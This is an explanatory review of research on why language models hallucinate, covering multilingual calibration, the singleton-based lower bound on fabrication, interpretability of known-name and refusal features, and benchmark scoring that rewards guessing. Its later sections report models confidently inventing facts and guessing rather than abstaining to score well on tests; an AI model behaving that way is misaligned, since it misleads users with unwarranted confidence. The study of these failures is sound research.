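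Their use of multiple choice may explain part of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues also describe resampling only the questions that produced confident errors, where comparing repeated answers is least likely to reveal a mistake. The tuned models repeated the false answer in 68% of those cases. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer by asking again may therefore get the same invention.

### English and everything else

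Terranova and colleagues found that the models were best calibrated in English, though the difference from French was too small to rule out chance. The other languages were German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. Higher accuracy explained part of English's advantage, but language still predicted expected calibration error (ECE) after the researchers controlled for accuracy. All seven languages have a lot of text online, so we can't tell from this result how well calibrated the models are in languages with less.

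Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, covered many more languages. They tested models in 15 languages on MMMLU, a set of exam questions that people translated from English, and in 122 on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to the option it chose. The table compares the MMMLU results for Llama 3 and Aya, a model Cohere built for multilingual use. Zhou and colleagues include English in their average for high-resource languages, but the results look different when English is separated out.

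| Model and languages | Right | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, English | 61% | 0.046 |
| Llama 3, eight other high-resource languages | 45% | 0.238 |
| Llama 3, six low-resource languages | 36% | 0.230 |
| Aya, English | 57% | 0.207 |
| Aya, eight other high-resource languages | 51% | 0.247 |
| Aya, six low-resource languages | 38% | 0.296 |

Outside English, Llama 3 was no worse calibrated in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Its expected calibration error in Yoruba was only 0.082, the second lowest of all the languages. It got just 27% of the Yoruba questions right, barely better than guessing, but its confidence was also low, so it was still well calibrated.

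Llama 3's results in this test also contradict the confidence claim. The model was generally underconfident outside English, so its confidence fell by more than its accuracy. Aya was overconfident in every language, including English. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, by contrast, the confidence of 25 models generally fell less than their accuracy outside English. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident seems to depend on how developers trained it, and perhaps on how researchers measured confidence.

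On Belebele, Llama 3's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.66). But each Belebele question comes with a passage containing the information needed, so this probably reflects how well the model reads each language more than how often it has seen particular facts. MMMLU is also an imperfect test of prevalence, because its questions cover the same facts in every language.

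Some of the miscalibration arises late in the model's computation. Zhou and colleagues calculated the probability of the final answer from the hidden state at each layer. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best a few layers earlier and then got worse. So in those languages, the earlier layers gave a better estimate of the model's accuracy than its final probabilities did. They also report that this pattern and English's overall advantage appeared in open-ended answers.

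### Weak tracking or none

An experiment on shopping recommendations comes closest to showing confidence that doesn't depend on evidence. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B the last 30 items each user had chosen and asked for ten more, with a confidence score for each. The share of recommendations that matched an item in the relevant catalogue ranged from 39% for Amazon toys to 99% for films, while average confidence stayed between 67% and 86%. The models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys, largely because they gave similar scores to both.

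Among the toys, too, average confidence hardly changed with popularity. Ravikumar grouped users by the popularity of an item they later chose. Between the more popular and less popular halves, the share of recommended items that were actually in the catalogue fell from 52% to 28% for Mistral and from 50% to 40% for Claude. Across all the catalogues, discarding the recommendations with the lowest confidence reduced the share of nonexistent items by at most 1.65 percentage points.

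However, as Ravikumar points out, a model's confidence score for a recommendation could mean "this person will like it" rather than "this product exists", which is what he wanted to test. When he reworded the prompt to mention the catalogue, Claude's average confidence in its recommendations of local businesses fell from 67% to 53%, even though more of the businesses it recommended were real. A toy missing from Amazon's catalogue may also exist elsewhere. The result is a good reason not to filter recommendations by stated confidence, but it is weaker evidence that confidence in factual answers doesn't depend on prevalence.

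In the factual tests, confidence usually fell with accuracy, but by less. For each point of accuracy lost between better-known and lesser-known subjects, confidence fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points in the models Ni and colleagues tested, except Qwen2.5 7B, where it didn't fall. In the two models in the PopQA comparison, it fell by an estimated 0.3 and 0.6 points. None of these models is among the strongest now available, and their results vary too much to assume that the figures hold for newer ones.

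Ni and colleagues also tested how much a model's confidence leaves out about whether its answer is correct. Using token probability alone, they correctly predicted whether an answer was right 78.4% of the time, averaged over their models and question types. Adding the subject's popularity raised this only to 79.2%, so token probability already captured most of the useful information in that measure of prevalence.

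Adding the answer's popularity and the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer raised it to 83.7%. But the article count partly checks the answer itself, because a film and a director who never appear in the same article probably have no connection. The results suggest that token probabilities do fall as evidence thins, though only weakly, and a developer with enough past answers to compare against could correct much of the overconfidence. Stated percentages are less dependable, since a model may report much the same number however much evidence it has.

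## The theorem that ties errors to facts seen once

Learning that Albert Einstein was born on 14 March doesn't help a model work out anyone else's birthday. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls facts like this arbitrary because no rule predicts them. Systematic facts do follow rules, so a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has ever written that down.

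Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated language model must fabricate arbitrary facts at a minimum rate, even if everything in its training data is true. They also proved that, under these assumptions, one can estimate this rate by counting the facts that appear only once in the training data.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

The proof uses the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which builds on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates how likely the next observation is to be something new. Suppose ten documents each give one person's birthday:

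Einstein, Einstein, Einstein, Einstein, Curie, Curie, Curie, Ahmed, Brandt, Castillo

Three of the ten observations (Ahmed, Brandt and Castillo) are singletons, so the estimated chance that the next document is about someone new is 30%.

We can see why this works by removing one document at random and checking whether its subject appears in the other nine. The subject is missing only if the document was a singleton, which happens three times in ten. The next document to arrive is in much the same position as the removed one, so its subject has about a three in ten chance of being new.

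The estimate is the number of singletons divided by the number of observations. Three of the five people on the list are singletons, but there were ten observations, so the estimate is 30% rather than 60%. It is very rough with so few observations, but with a million independent ones it is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true value at least 99% of the time.

Collecting more text doesn't necessarily reduce the share of singletons. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many long-tailed collections, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate pages from training data, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

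### The bound

The theorem applies to a model writing without a prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ:

fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The fabrication rate is the probability that a text the model writes contains a false statement of the kind being studied, such as a wrong birthday. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the n training documents, divided by n. Each true statement has at least e^s plausible false alternatives. The chance that the bound fails is δ, which one chooses in advance.

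All possible statements to which the model assigns the same probability form a group. The model is calibrated if each group's total probability matches how often the source of the training text produces statements from that group. Miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences across all groups, so it runs from 0 to 1.

The last two terms are often tiny. If δ is 1% and n is a million, the square root is about 0.006. The term before it is 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, which is negligible for facts like who ate what, where and when, because there are so many possible combinations. When both terms are negligible, a calibrated model's fabrication rate is at least about as high as the singleton rate.

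The bound is weak for birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the term is 300/364, or about 0.82, and the bound is useless unless the singleton rate is higher than that. A later version of the theorem fixes this.

To see why the bound holds, suppose the singleton rate is 30%. About 30% of new statements from the same source will then be facts missing from the training data, so a calibrated model must give about 30% of its probability to statements it has never seen. Nearly all of those statements are false, and the model can't tell from the training data which ones are true, so nearly all of that 30% goes to fabrications.

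Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, that every training document is true, and that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source. They also assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common. They prove a weaker bound for cases where this last assumption holds only roughly.

Real facts often follow patterns, such as a person eating the same lunch in the same place every day, and a model that learns these patterns can fabricate less than the bound implies. Kalai and Vempala also acknowledge that putting several facts in one document might lower the minimum fabrication rate. Errors in real training data would tend to raise it.

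The bound can't be improved much in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple algorithm that uses the singleton rate to divide its probability between seen and unseen statements, and spreads each share evenly. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its fabrication rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a similar bound differently, starting from the idea that writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. They also extended the bound to prompts and to the answer "I don't know".

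Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the source of the training text and half are random errors. A language model can take this test without further training. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that:

fabrication rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − calibration gap

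|V| is the number of valid statements. The calibration gap compares how often training text and the model's own output score above the threshold. If 60% of training examples do and 55% of the model's statements do, the gap is 0.05.

The model can misclassify a false statement as valid, which means giving it enough probability to write it at least sometimes, or a true statement as an error, which means giving it too little probability. A model with no calibration gap still writes low-probability statements as often as they occur in training text. True ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of its output, so the rest of the low-probability statements it writes must be false.

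If the training data lacks a person's birthday, the model's expected error rate on the test is 50%, however it labels the 365 dates. The proof was published with *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of the paper. Training can't depend on an answer that isn't in the data, so one can treat the correct date as if it were picked at random after training has finished.

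In Kalai and colleagues' example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data. The Good–Turing estimate implies that about 20% of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays are not in the data. The model misclassifies half of the test statements about these people, or 10% of the whole test. Doubling that error rate gives a fabrication rate of at least 20%.

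That figure ignores some corrections. The full bound for arbitrary facts, which holds with 99% probability, is:

fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for birthdays, and N is the number of training examples. With no calibration gap, the minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and under 8% for one million. The term that made the earlier bound useless for birthdays is now about half a percentage point, down from 82.

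### Rare facts and missing ones

The theorem guarantees errors on facts missing from the training data, and the number of singletons indicates how many such facts there are. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a calibrated algorithm that nearly achieves the minimum error rate. It memorizes every answer it has seen, even those it saw only once, and fabricates only when it never saw the question answered.

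The theorem therefore bounds the overall error rate but doesn't relate the error on each fact to that fact's frequency, so it doesn't imply that a model will do better on a fact it has seen twice than on one it has seen once. It also doesn't explain why BLOOM's accuracy in the experiment by Kandpal and colleagues kept rising from ten relevant documents to ten thousand. A learner with a perfect memory would need only one document, but real models have limited capacity and forget, which the theorem doesn't account for.

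The theorem is more relevant to differences between kinds of fact, because Kalai and Vempala show that the bound applies to each kind separately. They suggest that perhaps half of all posts about who ate what, and where, appear only once. If so, a calibrated model would fabricate about half of its statements of that kind.

They expect few references to appear only once in the training data, because even an uncited paper is usually listed on its authors' CVs, university pages and several indexes. On that view, the theorem doesn't explain invented references, and limited model capacity is a likelier cause. This fits the finding that larger models give better reference lists.

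But Kalai and Vempala may be too optimistic about obscure papers. Zhong and colleagues found almost no trace of the least-cited ones in an open training corpus. Their search was imperfect, but if many of those papers really are absent, the theorem predicts fabrication about them.

### How a model can escape the bound

The theorem is mainly about base models, which have had only pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that the calibration gap should be small at that stage. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text. Pretraining rewards better predictions, so it should remove most of the gap. The second stage of training has other goals and can bring the gap back.

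Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error rose sharply after instruction tuning, which seems to fit this account, but that error measures a different kind of calibration from the theorem's. It compares the probability of an answer's tokens with how often the answer is right. Calibration in the theorem is a property of a whole distribution over statements, and doesn't depend on whether a model that says it is 80% sure is right 80% of the time. A model that assigned every possible statement the same probability would be perfectly calibrated in the theorem's sense, even though almost everything it wrote would be false. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their measure is too hard to compute for many models.

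A poorly calibrated model can fabricate at a rate below the singleton rate, but it may not. For example, the tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested made more confident errors than their base versions.

Abstaining is a more reliable way to avoid fabrication. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never fabricates, but it is badly calibrated because it declines far more often than the people who wrote the training text did. They conclude that fabrication is inevitable only for base models, and argue that it persists in chat models partly because most tests reward guessing.

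Giving up calibration is not enough if the model still makes new claims. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. Under the same main assumptions about facts, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ:

fabrication rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

K is the largest possible number of true statements, and |U| is the number of statements the model hasn't seen. If there are a million unseen statements for every possible true one and δ is 1%, at least 99.99% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated.

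This result is less damning than it sounds because the framework doesn't define truth independently of the source. Das and Srivastava point out that if the source is Wikipedia, any statement missing from it counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true also rules out learning from patterns, which is how a model can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together.

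### Changing the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem by training models on data with different shares of singletons. They began with bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 entries sampled from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. A bigram model can fabricate by splicing entries together. For example, after a director who made two films, it may give the genre of the wrong one.

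As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false entries rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. The theorem allows the fabrication rate to be lower than the singleton rate if the model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration also rose.

The result supports the predicted relationship, but doesn't isolate singletons as the cause. The training sets were all the same size, so those with more singletons generally contained more distinct facts and repeated each one less often. Any model that learns better through repetition would probably show a similar trend.

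Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some training examples. In a set of 5,000 entries, including 312 of them twice halved the fabrication rate in some cases. The effect disappeared when they repeated every entry, because that left the relative frequencies unchanged.

They also tried this on four older language models, two versions of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained the models further on invented biographies, each giving a person's name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. In one test, 27.65% of the biographies were singletons. Two-thirds of the way through training, the researchers began repeating 5% of the examples ten times each. The smallest T5 model's fabrication rate fell by roughly 40%.

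The repetition worsened the model's calibration for the rest of training. At about this singleton rate, the best settings they tried reduced fabrication by up to 38%, but increased miscalibration by as much as 17% and used 50% more computing. Accuracy on direct questions, such as when a named person was born, stayed at about its level before the repetition, whereas it would have kept improving slowly under ordinary training.

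The best time to repeat examples differed between models. Repeating them late in training reduced fabrication in T5 but increased it in GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chat models. Early repetition reduced fabrication in GPT-2, but only by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages gave little or no benefit in any of the four models.

The 40% improvement is also less useful than it sounds to someone asking about an obscure person. Miao and Kearns measured fabrication in biographies that the models wrote without being asked about anyone in particular, so a model can score better by writing more often about people who appear repeatedly in its training data. The researchers warn of this, comparing it to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that Anthropic altered so that it kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge.

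### Discoveries and fabrications

A scientific discovery is also a statement that the training data lacks, so a model that never wrote anything new could not make one. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, adapted the theorem to discovery. The original assumptions leave almost no room for it, because they make all unseen statements roughly equally unlikely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues added a "frontier" of conjectures that the training data makes plausible but does not prove or disprove.

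On the frontier, the share of a model's conjectures that are true determines the ratio of discoveries to fabrications. If half are true, the model should make one discovery for every fabrication, and if a tenth are true, it should make one for every nine. More singletons in the training data lead a calibrated model to propose more new statements, which should increase both discoveries and fabrications.

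To test this, the researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of singletons from 0% to 100% and tested the models on materials that a public database had added after the training data ended. In a separate experiment, the models proposed single changes to a stretch of DNA that would give it a particular activity. In both fields, a higher share of singletons led to more discoveries.

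Fabrication also rose as the share of singletons increased. The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on materials that came from the same version of the database as its training data but were not in its training set. The model produced more incorrect formulas, along with more correct ones it had not been trained on. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the recorded material exactly, so some of the "fabrications" may be valid alternatives.

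Training on the same data three or five times largely removed the link between singletons and discoveries. The extra passes helped when there were few singletons, but a single pass worked best when there were many. The model's calibration error also grew with the share of singletons after repeated passes, but not after one. This fits the theorem, in which miscalibration weakens the link between singletons and new statements.

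However, these singletons differ slightly from those in the theorem. In the materials experiment, an example counted as a singleton if no other example used the same set of chemical elements. In the DNA experiment, a sequence counted if no other training sequence overlapped with it by more than 150 of its 200 bases. The experiments therefore varied how many examples had similar examples in the training data, not just how often the data stated the same fact.

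Uzunoglu and colleagues included a control that the experiments by Miao and Kearns lacked. They built training sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements, and changed only how many of those combinations appeared once. Discoveries still increased with the share of singletons, so the variety of the training data can't be the whole explanation. But that comparison counted only discoveries, so variety may still account for more of the rise in fabrication.

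## How a model recognises a name it knows

A model can abstain at the right times only if something inside it tracks what it has learned. Researchers have found such signals for the names of people, films and places. The probes that recovered a paper's citation count from a model's hidden state probably picked up a related signal. These signals mostly track whether a name is familiar, not whether the model has stored the particular fact someone asks about. A half-known name may therefore be more dangerous than an unknown one, because it can be familiar enough for the model to answer, and the model has usually learned enough about the subject to make a wrong answer plausible.

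### Features for known and unknown names

A feature is a direction in a model's hidden state that stands for something, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. The feature is active when the hidden state points partly along that direction. Features overlap because of superposition, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. The autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers work out what a direction stands for by reading the text that activates it.

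Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Do I Know This Entity?* to look for features that distinguish known names from unknown ones. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete statements about them, such as one naming the director of "12 Angry Men". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded names with exactly one right answer, which excluded some of the clearest examples of half-known names.

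They then gave each feature a score, based on whether it was active at the last token of a name:

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7. For features that detect unknown names, the subtraction is reversed. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of name, which ruled out any that worked only for basketball players. In Gemma 2 2B, the best known-name feature was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine". The best unknown-name feature was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "Turquoise Submarine".

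To see whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues adjusted them in the chat version of the model while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. The model normally declined some of the questions, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly all of them. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

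The unknown-name feature also seems to interfere with recall. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, copy facts about a name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced the weight they gave even to a known name.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features also affected whether the chat model refused. The model therefore seems to learn to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones in pretraining, and the second stage of training probably teaches it to decline when a name is unfamiliar.

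### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other and the next token for a single prompt. The graphs describe a simplified copy of the model, so the researchers tested their findings by changing features in the real one.

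They compared the basketball player Michael Jordan with Michael Batkin, a name they made up. When Claude continued plain text as a base model would, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and declined. The graphs suggest that the chat answers come about like this:

1. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. Declining is therefore the default.
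2. The name activates "unknown name" features, apparently also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. "Michael Jordan" also activates features specific to him, which activate "known answer" features. These suppress both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" features.
4. Other features, which respond to the word "sport", push the model towards naming one. For Jordan, nothing now opposes them, and the model answers "Basketball". For Batkin, the "can't answer" features win.

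Changing the features had roughly the effect this account predicts. Claude initially had a 99.7% probability of starting its reply about Batkin with the first word of a refusal. After Lindsey and colleagues boosted the "known answer" features, that fell to 9%, and the most likely reply became "Chess", at 51%. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, Claude gave uncertain replies, such as "Hypothetical".

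Boosting the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, which doesn't fit the proposed mechanism. Many of the other changes had an effect only when they were far larger than the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they have probably found only part of the mechanism. They also chose examples where their method worked, and it gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

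### A familiar researcher and the wrong paper

The same paper includes a fabrication that happened without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, Claude declined to name one.

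Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, but more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer the question about Karpathy too. When they boosted the features for Batson, Claude eventually credited him with "The Batson Principle", an invented work on business ethics.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes such errors to Claude recognising a name but knowing nothing else about the person. That doesn't quite fit the Karpathy case, because Claude had clearly learned that he works on deep learning, which is why its guess was plausible. One of the answers that Lindsey and colleagues reproduce goes on to name a paper that Karpathy did co-write. Claude may therefore have known a correct answer, and a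 more famous paper may have displaced it, as happens in knowledge overshadowing.

Wrong answers often name something more popular than the right answer. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found this in about 40–70% of the wrong answers it examined. Some of this would happen by chance, because almost any guess is more popular than a very obscure right answer. But displacement and recognition can work together, when a familiar name keeps the model from refusing and the model then names a famous paper instead of the right one.

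### Whether models use these features

Steering can exaggerate a feature's importance. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as large as the entire hidden state, which could change the answer through mechanisms the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, checked this with the same two Gemma features. They reproduced the original effect, with refusals rising from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names.

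They then changed the unknown-name feature only at the name itself. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the value it reached in the original steering, which was higher than on any unaltered question, raised refusals by 12 points.

They also tested 500 pairs of names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the more common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none. The hidden state evidently contains the information the model needs, but this feature carries very little of it.

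A broader signal worked better in Llama 3.1 8B. Che and Li used the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown names as the signal, and copied its value from questions about unknown names into matched questions about known ones. This reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals between the two kinds of question. But removing the signal from the questions about unknown names eliminated only 7% of that difference, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

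*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) also found that familiarity is easier to detect than to use to control a model's behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, the output of a single attention head separated real things from invented ones perfectly, and common real things from obscure ones almost perfectly (AUROC of 0.993), so the signal seems to reflect degrees of familiarity. Yet amplifying a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused. This was a different feature from the one Ferrando and colleagues steered, so the two results don't directly conflict.

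Other replications are small or mixed. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that steering also works in Arabic, even where the model wrongly places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Che and Li cite Caio Vicentino's replication in Qwen, where steering a single feature did not improve calibration and disabling several increased fabrication.

### Why fabrication should peak in the middle

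The idea that models decline by default leads to a testable prediction, even if no single feature controls refusals. The prediction assumes that a model declines when a name is unfamiliar, and that it needs less text to learn to recognise a name than to learn the facts associated with it. The second assumption is plausible because every article about a footballer repeats the player's name, while only some give a birthplace.

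Let r be the share of names that the model recognises at a given level of prevalence, and k the share of questions it answers correctly. If it answers whenever it recognises the name, and only then:

fabrication rate = r − k

The invented figures below show what this implies. The last column is for a model with the same knowledge that never declines.

| Prevalence of the name | Recognised | Correct | Declined | Fabricated | Fabricated if the model never declines |
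|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5% | 0% | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Low | 50% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| Moderate | 90% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| High | 100% | 95% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

Some models decline to answer about names they don't recognise. As a name becomes more common in the training data, such a model fabricates more about it for as long as recognition grows faster than accuracy, then less as accuracy catches up. It therefore invents more about moderately rare names than about famous ones, but less about the rarest names. A model that never declines fabricates more the rarer the name is.

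### Looking for the peak

To test this prediction, researchers would need to ask models about names at many levels of prevalence, from invented to famous, and count correct answers, refusals and fabrications separately. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done all of this, though several are relevant to parts of it.

Models seem to recognise a name before they can give facts about it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model, about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Even in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, a probe could distinguish the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly. But that model didn't give fully correct answers in all five attempts for any of the famous athletes. The larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19 of them. The grading was strict and penalised answers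 that ran out of space, but a more lenient standard gave the same pattern (6, 16, 24 and 33 athletes across the four models).

The other assumption did not hold for Bielik. The models had a clear internal signal that a name was unfamiliar, but they declined only twice and hedged once across 2,520 answers about all three groups.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B and reported the result closest to a peak.

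| Questions | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 62.2% | 0% | 37.8% |
| Obscure facts | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Events after the cutoff | 19.5% | 30.1% | 50.4% |

Wrong answers were most common in the middle row, as predicted, but probably for a different reason. Nearly all the questions about events after the cutoff mention a year, and 330 of the 488 came from files that Kazei wrote to elicit refusals. Qwen's refusals nearly always began by mentioning its knowledge cutoff, so the year in the question probably prompted them. Many of the questions also contained no unfamiliar name. For example, one of the obscure ones asked who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony.

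Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default and needs a special cue to decline, the reverse of what Anthropic found in Claude. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, giving wrong answers to only 12 of the 488 questions about later events. If the default depends on how developers train a model after pretraining, as Kazei suggests, only some models should show a peak.

Results for Llama 3 8B count against a simple peak. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers that draw on what the model has learned about the subject, like the Karpathy error, from those that don't. From the least to the most popular subjects, the first kind rose from 1% to 14% of answers while the second fell from 94% to 34%, so total errors fell from 95% to 48%. Correct answers and the two kinds of error add up to 100%, so the figures include no refusals and test the prediction only for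 a model that always answers.

Two findings from earlier experiments are compatible with a peak. In *Head-to-Tail*, GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about obscure entities than about popular ones, as we would expect if the obscure entities were past the peak. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were most common in a middle range of popularity, but that range is so wide that it may simply contain most of the questions. The near-zero correlation that Born and colleagues found for medical codes is weak evidence either way, because a straight-line correlation can miss a peak in the middle.

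A proper test would also have to keep the type of question constant. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) used 3,000 invented subjects, so the models had no facts to recall about any of them, yet the four models' fabrication rates depended strongly on which relation the question asked about. The paper tests the explanation that models fabricate more when a simple linear calculation can turn a subject into a plausible answer. Its measure of this correlated at about 0.68 with the fabrication rate, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the names and prompts. If questions about half-known people involved more of these relations than questions about obscure people, fabrication could peak for half-known people even if recognition played no part.

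## Why some models guess where others decline

When Jung and Gonen asked models about concepts that don't exist, Gemma 3 12B fabricated ten times as often as Llama 3.1 8B, though neither could have had any evidence. One way to describe this is that each model answers only when its confidence is above some threshold, so two models with the same gaps in their knowledge will fabricate at different rates if their thresholds differ. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates a model's threshold by letting it abstain and finding the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or decline. Developers mostly set this threshold indirectly, through the example answers and rewards they use in training, and perhaps through the tests they want their models to do well on.

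### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues' theorem about singletons applies mainly to base models, but they also argue that fabrication survives later training because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering and none by declining, so guessing raises its average score however small p is. Even a random guess at someone's birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average. If two models know the same things and only one guesses when unsure, the guesser will score higher. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit at most.

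A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is between 0 and 1. The average score for answering is then:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the right-hand side by 1 − t gives p − t. Answering therefore beats declining only when p is greater than t.

If t is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty as 2, but that would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70%, it loses 0.2 points on average and should decline.

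Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold in the instructions for each question. They also want this scoring added to the tests that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench, which measures how well models fix software. Otherwise, they argue, a model that does well on a separate test of hallucination will still look worse on most leaderboards.

### Stating a penalty is not enough

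Current evidence suggests that many models would keep guessing even when told that wrong answers lose points. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. They almost never abstained, and as the penalty rose, their scores soon fell below what they would have earned by declining every question. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), raising the penalty barely changed models' stated confidence, but they still gave wrong answers when the risk wasn't worth taking.

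In other tests, models responded to instructions about when to abstain, but not correctly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when its instructed confidence threshold was only 10%. It also cites several results in which the wording of the option to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty. In one experiment, having the model state its confidence and then applying the threshold with software worked better.

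The rule also depends on a model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, which is least reliable on rare facts. GPT-4o mini was right on about 35% of the rare PopQA questions it attempted, but its average confidence was an estimated 92%. If it answered those questions under a threshold of 0.75, it would lose an average of about 1.6 points per question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule and also argues that the rule supplies an incentive but not the knowledge needed to act on it.

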